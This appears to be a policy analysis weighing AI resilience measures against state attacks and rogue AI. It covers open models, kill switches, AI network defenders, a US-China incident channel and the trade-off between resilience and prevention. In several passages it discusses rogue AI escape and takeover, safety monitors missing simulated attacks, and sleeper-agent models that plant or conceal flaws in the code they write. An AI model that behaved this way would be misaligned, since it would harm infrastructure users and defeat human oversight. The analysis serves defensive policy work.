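Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, have since adapted the method to companies that deploy AI agents, and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. A company can increase vulnerability by building agents into critical services, and increase coping capacity by giving customers tools that detect failures early. However, public documents show what a company says about its products, not how those products would perform in an outage. Simons and colleagues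 also warn against letting "resilience" become an empty buzzword that leaves everyone else to adjust to whatever technology companies release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) similarly says that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

Bengio and colleagues conclude that current efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Funding is also uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers causes other than resilience.

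Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests one way to test preparations before a crisis. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan with a public authority, stating what they would do in a given scenario and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then find plans that conflict, such as two utilities that both expect to borrow the same spare transformer. Drills would check whether the plans work. For a recovery plan, the most useful thing to measure is how long recovery takes. A utility could disconnect from outside networks, wipe a copy of its control system and rebuild it from backups. The number of days this took could replace the guess of five or 20 in a calculation like the one above.

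## Which measures help against one threat and worsen the other?

Backups and trained repair crews seldom help an attacker. Some other policies that go by the name of resilience can. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make resilience their main strategy against catastrophic risks from AI, yet concede that part of it could backfire. They expect AI to spread over decades and to stay under human control, as electricity did. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

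- **Society's foundations**, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Capacity to respond**, including research on risks, transparency from developers, expertise in government and international cooperation.
- **Direct defences**, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI.
- **Decentralisation**, which covers competition between developers (including open model releases), wide access to AI for defence, and many regulators instead of one.

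Narayanan and Kapoor call every measure except decentralisation "no regret". They write that stopping people who misuse AI requires spreading power out, but that doing so might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, because stopping such a system would require central control over the technology. They would still pursue decentralisation cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

They contrast AI that remains a tool with AI that becomes superintelligent, which is not quite the same as contrasting a state threat with rogue AI. A hostile government falls in the tool category, along with terrorists and exploitative companies. But a rogue AI need not be superintelligent to do harm, so the conflict between measures against the two threats could start earlier than they suggest. It could also affect policies they call no-regret. For instance, an incentive for defenders to use AI may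 put an unreliable system in charge of a power company's network.

### Open models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists several benefits of open models, whose weights anyone can download, including outside scrutiny and a wider spread of power. Against a hostile state, the main benefit is independence. A hospital can keep running its own copy when its supplier is offline, and defenders can remove refusals like those that initially blocked Hugging Face's investigators. The hostile state can download the model too, but it gains little if its own models are as good, while weaker states and criminals gain more.

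Open release has worse effects if the danger is a rogue AI. Bengio and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a release is irreversible and that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily. Closing accounts, which stopped the Chinese campaign of 2025, would not stop a downloaded model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that a model's flaws also spread quickly. If an open model tended to keep attacking after signs that its target was real, its developer could correct the next version but not the copies already in use.

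Open weights also help safety researchers, who can examine a model without its developer's permission. How much danger a release adds depends on what people could already do with other models, and *Open Technical Problems* calls this unclear. The scenario in RAND's European exercises assumed that a release does add danger. Officials were responding to criminals' misuse of a fictional model from a developer their government had funded. Then, as Shamir and colleagues describe, an open-weight competitor appeared with equal abilities and few safety limits, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer.

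Being ready to change course does not help much here, because a government cannot recall published weights the way it can reverse a competition policy. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* proposes few extra rules for AI at about the present level, including open models, and much closer work with governments if superintelligence arrives. Before each release, somebody would have to decide which of these categories the model falls into.

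A staged release reduces the conflict. The developer gives defenders early access, tests the model with its safeguards removed, and publishes the weights only if the results are acceptable. Open models already trail the leading closed ones by about eight months, according to Fist and colleagues. If defenders repair 10% of their remaining flaws each month, 43% are left after eight months, and a further four-month wait reduces that to 28%. The extra wait delays access for researchers and small companies outside the early-access group, and it achieves little if another developer publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which also looks for a middle path on open models, argues that such preparation should reinforce the governance of AI, not replace it.

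The conflict would disappear if society's defences were good enough. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would work against both a rogue AI and a hostile state, and would make even open models existentially safe. So few of the flaws that AI found in 2026 have been repaired that no government should release models on the assumption that such defences exist.

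*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports substantial agreement on near-term policy between Kapoor's camp and forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their conclusions about resilience and decentralisation can hold without it. However, it also warns of a world in which anyone can build weapons of mass destruction, a concern that is hard to reconcile with publishing the most capable models.

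### Competition, wide access and many regulators

Narayanan and Kapoor compare dependence on one AI model to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when a single worm could infect computers everywhere. Using models from several suppliers would limit the damage from a flaw in any one model, but it would also give a rogue AI more places to start.

Suppose each supplier's model has a 5% chance a year of failing badly, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that every customer is affected at once. With three, the chance that all of them fail falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 14%. A country under attack by a state mostly wants to avoid losing every supplier at once, so three are better than one. But if a rogue AI can spread from whichever developer loses control of it, three may be worse, because a single failure may be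 enough to let it spread.

A government can get much of the benefit of competition without encouraging a race. It can require hospitals and power companies to have a second AI supplier, and require all developers to pass the same safety tests before they use or sell a powerful model. The hospitals and power companies then pay for two systems and the staff to run them. The tests burden small developers most, so they may reduce the competition the policy was meant to protect.

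A developer can give defenders wide access without releasing the model's weights, by running the model on its own computers and letting vetted organisations use it. The developer can then cut off a hacker or stop a malfunctioning agent. Vetting can be fooled, as the Chinese operators showed by posing as security testers. It also takes time, and small utilities without staff to handle the application may not get access.

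Having many regulators is meant to limit the damage that one mistaken or captured agency can do. In an emergency, however, each agency may wait for another to order a shutdown, and developers may move to the most lenient one. A government could leave routine rules to many agencies and give one of them a narrow emergency power that expires after a few days unless a court or legislature renews it. That power could still be abused.

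### AI that defends networks and rewrites code

An AI that guards a network can disconnect an infected machine in seconds, which is useful when a state's AI attacks at the same speed. But if it malfunctions or an attacker takes it over, it already has the wide access a rogue AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that letting AI make safety decisions by itself increases the danger such measures are supposed to reduce. OpenAI uses AI more narrowly, to monitor the company's own agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitor alerts staff, who must pause an agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. Monitors still miss many attacks. In a test at Anthropic, half of 40 simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and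 the monitor caught only eight every time. A safer design lets the defending AI take only steps that engineers can easily undo, such as isolating one machine for an hour, and leaves the rest to a person. The organisation must then pay for night staff and accept a slower response to attacks that need a bigger step.

Using AI to translate old code into Rust would remove most memory errors, but it would also let a few models write software that runs on millions of machines. A rogue model could plant a flaw in that software to use later. The two threats could also combine, since a state might tamper with a model's training so that it writes good code except in certain projects. Such a model is a sleeper agent, meaning that it behaves well until a hidden trigger appears. Rust's compiler would not catch these flaws, because a program can be memory-safe and still accept a secret password. Fist and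 colleagues recommend both the translation and a government office that would test American AI for sleeper agents. Large-scale translation should arguably wait until that testing works.

Independent review is one safeguard. If two independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a planted flaw, both will miss it 1% of the time. That figure depends on the reviewers being different. Copies of the model that wrote the code might all overlook the same flaw, or conceal it, so at least one reviewer should be a human or another developer's model. Review adds to the computing bill, and most repair programmes are already short of human experts.

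A machine-checked proof gives stronger protection. Engineers specify mathematically what a program must and must not do, an AI writes the program together with a proof that it complies, and a small checking program verifies every step. The AI need not be trustworthy, because a false proof fails the check. However, the proof covers only what the engineers specified, so a program with a second password can pass if the specification does not rule one out. Since careful specifications take a lot of expert time, it makes sense to begin with small, critical components, such as the code that checks signatures on software updates.

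### Powers to switch things off

A government facing a rogue AI may want to disable networks, vehicles or AI chips across the country. A central control room would let it do this quickly, but a hostile state that seized the control room could disable them too.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should work only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Withdrawing licences could deprive a rogue AI of computing power. But an intruder who controlled the licensing system could also cut off the AI that defenders rely on. A rogue AI might also be running on a rival state's chips, which American licensing would not cover unless other countries had agreed to the scheme.

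Global measures are riskier still. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the internet, using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and sending specialised AI after the rogue one. According to a summary of the paper in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of these is reliable, all could do catastrophic collateral damage, and there is a danger of nuclear retaliation. The pulse would come from a nuclear explosion, and another nuclear power might not believe that it was aimed at a rogue AI.

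Switches that need a person on site are much harder to seize remotely, but they require more staff and take longer to use. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping two people at each of 500 sites would take about 5,000. If a rogue AI doubles the number of machines it controls every half-hour, it will control 16 times as many by the time staff complete a two-hour journey. Engineers can avoid this delay for small areas by keeping remote switches there, and require physical keys only for shutdowns that would black out a region. Manual backups limit the harm if somebody misuses a switch, and would also be needed after a mistaken shutdown.

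### Fast retaliation and secrecy

A country that fears the devastating first cyber strike Mitre warned of has a reason to prepare to retaliate within minutes, before it loses the ability to. The threat of retaliation may deter a rival government but not a rogue AI, and retaliating that quickly leaves no time to find out whether an attack came from the rival, a rogue AI or a system the rival has lost control of.

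The alternative is to protect weapons and command systems well enough to survive a first strike, so that leaders can spend days on attribution and still make a credible threat of retaliation. Such protection is expensive, and a delay may worry allies or look weak at home. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This should help a little, although a person with only two minutes to decide would still count as involved.

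Keeping weaknesses secret can delay their repair. Smith and colleagues report that RAND's players wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure so they could decide what to unplug. A rival's spies would want that list too, and keeping it from them gives the infrastructure's owners time to make repairs, if the owners can see it. But secrecy does little to stop a rogue AI that already has the list or can find the flaws itself, and the AI benefits from every repair that secrecy delays. It benefits in the same way when a government hides flaws so that it can use them against others.

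Time-limited secrecy reduces the problem. Whoever finds a flaw tells the owner privately and publishes it after a deadline, which in the software industry is often 90 days. A national list can stay offline, with each operator seeing only its own part. The deadline exposes organisations that cannot patch in time, including many with old industrial equipment, so regulators would need to grant exceptions. An offline list is also slower to update and to use in a crisis.

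### The channel to China

A prepared channel to Beijing is most useful in the mixed case, where a government has lost control of a military AI. That government could warn its rival before the attack looks deliberate and explain how to recognise the AI agents. The channel would also help against a rogue AI with no state behind it. But if China is attacking deliberately, its officials can use the conversation to stall or to learn which American systems have failed.

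The US and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House's announcement covers "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one covers "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments will also speed up work on military crisis communications. As of mid-November, they had still not said publicly how the channel would be staffed or what procedure would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

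Communication channels between the United States and China have failed in past crises. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and after an air collision near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence telephone link during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon dispute of 2023. A call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, and an AI attack could be over by then.

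*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes regular meetings with shared definitions, a notification procedure and a joint review after each incident. The proposal is based on a military maritime agreement that lasted because its scope was narrow and both sides found it useful. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. The notification form could describe how to recognise the attacking software without naming its victims, which would limit what a hostile China could learn but make the message less useful to the people trying to contain the attack. Beijing could ignore a notification in either form. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, similarly warns that rivalry will overshadow the dialogue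 unless both governments act in line with their stated aims.

### Effects under each threat

The table shows each measure without the safeguards described above. "Evidence" means a real case, test or exercise is relevant to the entry. Nobody has measured the overall effect of any of these measures.

| Measure | State threat | Rogue AI | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of highly capable models | Helps defenders; also arms weaker states (judgement) | Worsens, since nobody can recall copies; helps safety research (evidence on recall) | Worsens, since any state can strip the safeguards and lose control (judgement) |
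| Competition between AI suppliers | Helps by avoiding a single point of failure (evidence from Windows worms) | Worsens if developers race or more of them lose control (judgement) | Unclear (judgement) |
| Wide access to hosted AI for defence | Helps, though attackers can pose as defenders (evidence) | Helps repair flaws; adds agents that may malfunction (judgement) | Helps while the developer can still cut off access (judgement) |
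| Many regulators | Helps if one is captured (judgement) | Worsens if none can act quickly (judgement) | Worsens for the same reason (judgement) |
| AI defence with little human review | Helps with speed (judgement) | May worsen, since monitors miss attacks and hold wide access (evidence on misses) | Worsens if a state corrupts the defending AI (judgement) |
| AI-written critical code | Helps by removing memory errors (judgement) | Worsens if the model plants flaws (judgement) | Worsens if a state has tampered with the model (judgement) |
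| Central shutdown powers | Worsens if the state seizes them (judgement) | Helps if the AI is within reach (judgement) | Unclear; the AI may be running abroad (judgement) |
| Fast retaliation | May deter (judgement) | Worsens by preventing cooperation (evidence from exercises) | Worsens (judgement) |
| Secrecy about weaknesses | Helps for a while (judgement) | Little help, and it delays repairs (judgement) | Worsens if the AI already has the list (judgement) |
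| Channel to China | Little help; China has ignored calls (evidence) | Helps if Beijing answers (judgement) | Helps most (judgement) |

Narayanan and Kapoor say robust policies should stay "helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Hardly any measure passes this test if it is taken literally, because even a backup generator wastes money if no attack or accident comes. A workable standard would require a measure to clearly reduce the loss from a state attack and from a rogue AI attack. The most it could add to the loss in any other future would also have to stay below a limit the government has set in advance. Those other futures should include the mixed case, no attack, and the adversary gaining control of the measure itself. If nobody can estimate the possible harm, the government must be able to withdraw the measure before the harm occurs. Publishing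 the weights of a model that might be dangerous fails this last condition because the weights cannot be recalled.

A measure should be assessed together with its safeguard. Suppose that AI-written code prevents 20 points of damage in either kind of attack by removing old flaws, but that flaws planted by the model would add 30 points if the attacker were a rogue AI. Without review, the new code is 20 points better against a state and 10 points worse against a rogue AI. Suppose also that independent review prevents nine-tenths of the damage from planted flaws, at an expense equivalent to 5 points of damage. With review, the gain is 15 points against a state and 12 against a rogue AI. If nobody attacks, the loss is 5 points plus the cost of rewriting the code. The reviewed version could count as robust, but only if the budget for rewriting the code includes the reviewers from the start.

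## What could make resilience the wrong priority?

A measure can help against both a rival state and a rogue AI and still be a poor choice for next year's budget. The regret calculations gave one example, in which the planner's scenarios include a rogue AI that overwhelms every defence. Most objections to putting resilience first concern what happens when a government with too few experts and a suspicious rival tries to carry out the policy, and they apply even if no AI is that powerful.

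### Money and experts taken from prevention

Resilience and prevention compete more for people than for money. A government can borrow money to buy transformers or stock food, but it has a limited supply of security engineers. An engineer who could segment a hospital's network could also help an AI developer keep its models inside a test environment. Legislators' time is limited too, so a bill on backup power may delay one on AI safety tests.

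Suppose one engineer at an AI developer cuts the yearly chance of an AI system escaping and doing $100 billion of damage by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $10 million a year. In a hospital system, the same engineer would save $50 million in an outage that happens once in ten years, which is worth $5 million a year. The engineer should then work at the developer, even though the hospital work helps against more kinds of attack. If the outage happened every four years, the hospital work would be worth $12.5 million a year, and the engineer should work there instead. Nobody has measured either benefit, so a government that moves experts into resilience is guessing how much benefit it gives up elsewhere.

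Climate policy has used "no-regrets" measures for longer, and its record on emissions is the clearest warning about relying on them. In the early 1990s George H. W. Bush's administration refused binding limits on greenhouse gases, largely because it considered the science too uncertain. It relied instead on measures with other benefits, such as voluntary schemes for efficient lighting. According to a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, the administration expected its 1992 plan to hold the rise in emissions between 1990 and 2000 to between 1.4 and 6%, against 13% without the plan. Emissions rose by 14.3%. Bill Clinton's administration added more programmes, also mostly voluntary, and blamed their shortfall mainly on unexpected economic growth and incomplete funding from Congress.

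These measures were meant to cost little or nothing, and they let two presidents avoid asking Congress for the power to limit emissions. But they may not have caused the delay. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy, so binding limits would probably have failed anyway.

Adaptation to climate change is a closer parallel to resilience, and its record is mixed. *Adaptation Policy* (2015), from the Colorado research institute CIRES, summarises a review of more than 150 works, which found that some supposedly no-regrets measures had made people more vulnerable. In Ghana, workers whose farming and fishing were at risk from climate change began making charcoal, which damaged the forests and put their communities in greater danger. The review, *The dynamics of vulnerability* by Dilling, Daly and colleagues,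 argues that fixing existing weaknesses helps with today's weather but may not be enough for a changed climate. Similarly, a hospital prepared for ordinary ransomware may not be ready for an AI that keeps reinfecting machines after staff restore them.

Preston, Dow and Berkhout (2013), in *The Climate Adaptation Frontier*, explain that politicians like low-regret adaptation measures because they avoid trade-offs that might delay a plan. IIED (2025), a research institute in London, finds that small steps were enough for a time to give "the appearance of progress". Chatham House's *Transformative adaption and renewal* warns that defensive measures can divert resources from deeper change. The record also does not show that adaptation was generally cheap. Josephson, Guerra Su and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Climate Adaptation*, advise scepticism about many estimates of its costs and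 benefits.

Supporters of adaptation have a good reply. *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, from the American think tank AEI, credits adaptation and economic development with long-term falls in damage and death rates from climate hazards, even though adaptation received little attention or money. It also denies that there is a trade-off between adaptation and cutting emissions. Adaptation's costs and benefits arise in much the same place and at much the same time, so a town can build a sea wall without waiting for a treaty. Similarly, a hospital can buy a generator before there is any agreement on AI.

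Spending on resilience to AI does not yet seem to be taking money from prevention. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the AI industry instead put resources into restricting access to models and underfund defences against cyberattack. The climate record suggests a political danger, that leaders may use cheap measures to put off a decision they would rather avoid. A legislature can reduce this danger by voting on resilience and prevention together, for instance by funding backups in the same bill that sets safety tests for AI developers.

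### Defences that come too late

On 6 August 2026, Fist and colleagues estimated that Chinese and open-weight models trail the leading American ones by about eight months. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos in April, so they expected Chinese organisations to have something comparable by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare.

At least one release since then fits that timing. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November, about seven months after the Mythos announcement. Only a comparison on the same tasks could show whether it matches Mythos. A developer can leave dangerous material out of an open model's training data, but Fist and colleagues note that nobody has a robust way to stop people from retraining the model on it later. Defenders should not rely on such filtering.

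Nor have they made good use of the time, since repairs to open-source software still lag far behind the discovery of flaws.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a leading model and its widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer". If defenders need 12 months to prepare for each new level of hacking ability and attackers get it after eight, the defenders would always be four months behind. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cyber abilities double about every five months. At that rate, the attackers' models would always be about 1.7 times as capable as the ones the defences were built for.

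Defenders can close that gap by working faster or by lengthening the buffer. Chinese companies shorten the buffer by training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Preventing distillation could add about seven months to the American lead, according to a US industry estimate that Fist and colleagues cite. In the example, that would turn the four-month deficit into a three-month margin. However, the American companies have a reason to estimate high, because distillation helps their competitors.

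If a rogue AI escaped from a leading developer, defenders would have no buffer of time in which to prepare. The AI could be more capable than any model they had used to test their networks, and controls on exports to China would not delay it. The objection that resilience may come too late is therefore more serious when the threat is a rogue AI than when it is a state catching up.

The best reply is that some defences are nearly as useful if they arrive late. A generator works whichever model caused the blackout, and a hospital that divides its network too late for one generation of models will have that defence in place for the next. A government short of time should therefore start with offline backups, credentials that grant less access and practice at working by hand, which take only months. Rewriting 100 million lines of code by 2030 is still worthwhile, but it cannot be the main defence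 in 2027.

### Governments that cannot deliver

Resilience could be the wrong priority if the government can't carry it out. It needs legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and somebody to get warnings and advice to thousands of schools, hospitals and small companies. The US government has a poor reputation for such work. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this objection in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They blame decades in which Washington added procedures and gave more and more people the power to block a decision.

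Private companies may invest too little in resilience. Jackson draws on research from after the September 11 attacks to describe a weakest-link problem, in which a company that expects to suffer from its neighbours' poor security has less reason to pay for its own. Jackson also concludes from the COVID-19 pandemic that building resilience at every level of society is hard and may be getting harder.

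Restricting AI models also needs a competent government, though it looks easier than building resilience because it takes fewer people. *Government control of AI has begun*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes how the White House intervened over Anthropic's Mythos model without specific legal authority or any threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the intervention. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A better regime would need staff who can judge how dangerous a model is. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year.

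Partial restriction also tends to protect less than partial resilience. Suppose ten developers hold models that a government wants to keep out of circulation, and each has a 95% chance of preventing a leak this year. The chance that nothing leaks is about 60%, and one leak may be enough to spread the models' capabilities everywhere. If a resilience programme reaches 60% of hospitals, those hospitals can keep working. This comparison overstates the benefit of partial resilience where everyone depends on a shared system, such as a payment network, that either works or does not.

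Ee and Kraprayoon think the US government still has time to hire technical staff and build resilience. If it doesn't, they expect later jumps in AI's abilities to leave a choice between a crackdown and accepting the model. Winter and Bullock would also build government capacity now while avoiding heavy regulation. Weak capacity is therefore a reason to fund capacity first and to favour measures that need few decisions, such as a rule that public hospitals buy only equipment they can update.

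### Feeling safe enough to take more risk

People sometimes respond to added safety by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. According to the CIRES summary, flood defences led more people to live on flood plains, so a breach would do more harm. AI developers might likewise move faster if they thought society could cope with their mistakes.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund (2000), which found risk compensation in some settings but not in others. It depended on how visible the safety measure was, how effective people thought it was, how much reason they had to change their behaviour, and how much control they had. A developer in a race has a strong reason to move faster and controls its own pace. It probably pays little attention to a hospital's backups, though a well-publicised national programme would be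 harder to miss. Applying these factors to AI companies is guesswork, because nearly all the research concerns personal injury and health.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If resilience made disaster seem milder, it could remove a reason to stop racing.

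But the level of risk may not be what drives developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of private risk. The main finding was that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a competitor's lead may tempt them to cut corners more than good national defences would.

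Resilience could backfire if feeling protected leads developers and governments to take more risks. If resilience cuts the damage from each incident by 40%, total damage rises only if incidents become more than two-thirds more frequent. A government can make such an increase less likely by holding developers liable for the full damage their systems cause, including the cost of recovery. Liability would not restrain a rival government that is racing for military reasons.

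### Defences that look like preparation for war

A government may fear a rival's defences if it thinks they would let the rival attack safely. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to destroy the other's cities even after a first strike. A country that could protect its cities might strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued in 1967 that a large missile defence would only lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which left most of both countries undefended against ballistic missiles.

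The dispute returned in 1983, when Ronald Reagan proposed a new missile shield. He admitted that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused Washington of trying to disarm the Soviet Union.

Civil defence also caused suspicion. In the 1970s some American analysts took Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as a sign that Soviet leaders thought they could survive and win a nuclear war. But the Central Intelligence Agency concluded in 1978 that the civil defence programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to risk one.

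Most recovery measures do not threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent the way missile defence can. Backup generators in American hospitals, for example, would not protect American cities from Chinese nuclear weapons, and China does not depend for its survival on being able to black out those hospitals. Generators also help after storms and faulty software updates, so a peaceful motive is easy to believe. A defence cannot provoke a rogue AI the way it can provoke a government that is watching for signs of war, although the AI might still adapt to it.

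The comparison is stronger for AI developers. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' proposed scheme of mutual sabotage, each power relies on being able to disable the other's AI projects. If American data centres became impossible to sabotage while Chinese ones remained exposed, Beijing might suspect a bid for dominance and act before the protection was complete. But weakly protected data centres make it easier for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape. Starting with hardware limits on outgoing data would partly address this problem. These limits make the weights harder to copy but leave the power supply and cooling as exposed as before, so they should alarm Beijing less.

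### Restricting access to dangerous models

Derek Thompson, an American journalist, accepts that AI's economic effects have so far been ordinary but thinks its dangers are not. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who summarise his argument in order to answer it, Thompson argues that AI develops abilities even its makers do not foresee and could quickly become dangerous in many fields. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. One strength of this argument is that a government can restrict a handful of companies much sooner than it can prepare every hospital.

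Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions would have to keep growing. Nuclear weapons controls have been partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. To keep an ability out of reach, a government would eventually have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones. If restriction gains only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to build resilience. They add that one technical advance that made training cheaper could defeat a policy of restriction alone.

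Kapoor and Narayanan also point to earlier technologies. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software but later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Tools that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years, and defenders have benefited from free access to them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading websites. People controlled the tools in these examples, so the examples offer little guidance on a rogue AI.

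Toner reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two targets for policy. A government can try to control the most advanced models, which need huge computing clusters, or a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Controlling a fixed ability gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Permanent control would therefore become more invasive and less effective.

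Toner still supports short delays before releasing open models, and better forecasts of dangerous abilities, because both give defenders more time. But Toner accepts that they may not have enough time to avoid a catastrophe. The argument is also narrower than the case for resilience, because it concerns terrorists and other people who misuse AI. Toner explicitly leaves out AI takeover, where society has no comparable experience of adapting. The argument also doesn't settle how to deal with China, since a major power can train its own advanced models.

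### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They argued that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. Fist and colleagues find some evidence that full automation is close, and think the claim of serious risks is plausible but hard to measure. In their version of pacing, the government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to shift computing power and staff towards wider use of existing AI, safety research or resilience.

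Fist and colleagues also claim that resilience could raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary. They think that if computer networks had been highly secure and defenders had been able to patch them quickly, Mythos need not have led to restrictions. Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down costs $20 billion in delayed benefits and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage. Slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of the attack exceeds 20%. If resilience halves the damage, that threshold rises to 40%.

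Resilience lowers the threshold for an emergency shutdown because it reduces the cost of the shutdown itself, but it raises the threshold for slowing because it reduces the damage from an attack. A government that overrates its defences will therefore slow down too late. If an attack would really cause $80 billion in damage, the right threshold is 25%, and a government that waits for 40% takes more risk than it intended.

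If the danger is a rogue AI, slowing AI development gives researchers time before the dangerous system exists, which no backup can do. Its main weakness is that a rival may not slow down too. Fist and colleagues would extend the American lead so that companies could be careful without falling behind, and they want technology that lets each side check the other's compliance. Most of that technology has no working prototype yet.

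### Does resilience win long competitions?

Jackson argues that resilience, as well as being a safeguard, can decide who benefits most from AI. Jackson separates the sprint to build advanced AI from the marathon of using it. During the marathon, accidents and misuse reduce the benefits, so a country that suffers less from them may overtake one that started earlier. In Jackson's notional example, the sprint's runner-up has costs from AI incidents only 5% lower than the winner's and still overtakes it.

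How long a more resilient runner-up takes to overtake the winner of the AI race depends on how harmful AI is. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and harm from incidents offsets 90 of the winner's and 85.5 of the runner-up's, leaving them 10 and 14.5. If the runner-up starts two years later, it overtakes the winner about six and a half years after the winner began. But if incidents offset only 10 of the winner's benefits, the two countries gain 90 and 90.5 a year, and catching up takes about 360 years. A small advantage in resilience therefore lets the runner-up catch up quickly only if incidents offset most of AI's benefits.

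The argument also assumes that the winner does not use its lead to end the long-term competition. A country that turned advanced AI into decisive military power might never let a rival catch up. Jackson sets aside extreme abundance and human extinction to study the futures in between, and says the paper is not an argument against prevention. The paper supports investing in resilience as well as prevention, which is a weaker claim than saying resilience should come first.

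The table sets out what supporters of each priority would have to show. The last column is a judgement about the evidence.

| Priority | What its supporters would have to show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | The next expert or dollar prevents more damage here than in defending society | Nobody has measured it |
| Restricting access | Restrictions last long enough for defenders to prepare, at an acceptable cost in freedom | Comparable open models tend to follow within months, and defenders have used the time poorly |
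| Slowing the frontier | Rivals slow down too, or the leader can afford to, and developers use the time for safety | Many AI company employees want the option, but the means of checking compliance are immature |
| Resilience | Defences arrive in time, work well enough against each threat, and do not encourage recklessness | Recovery measures have shortened past outages, but repairs are slow and nobody has tested the whole approach against an AI attack |
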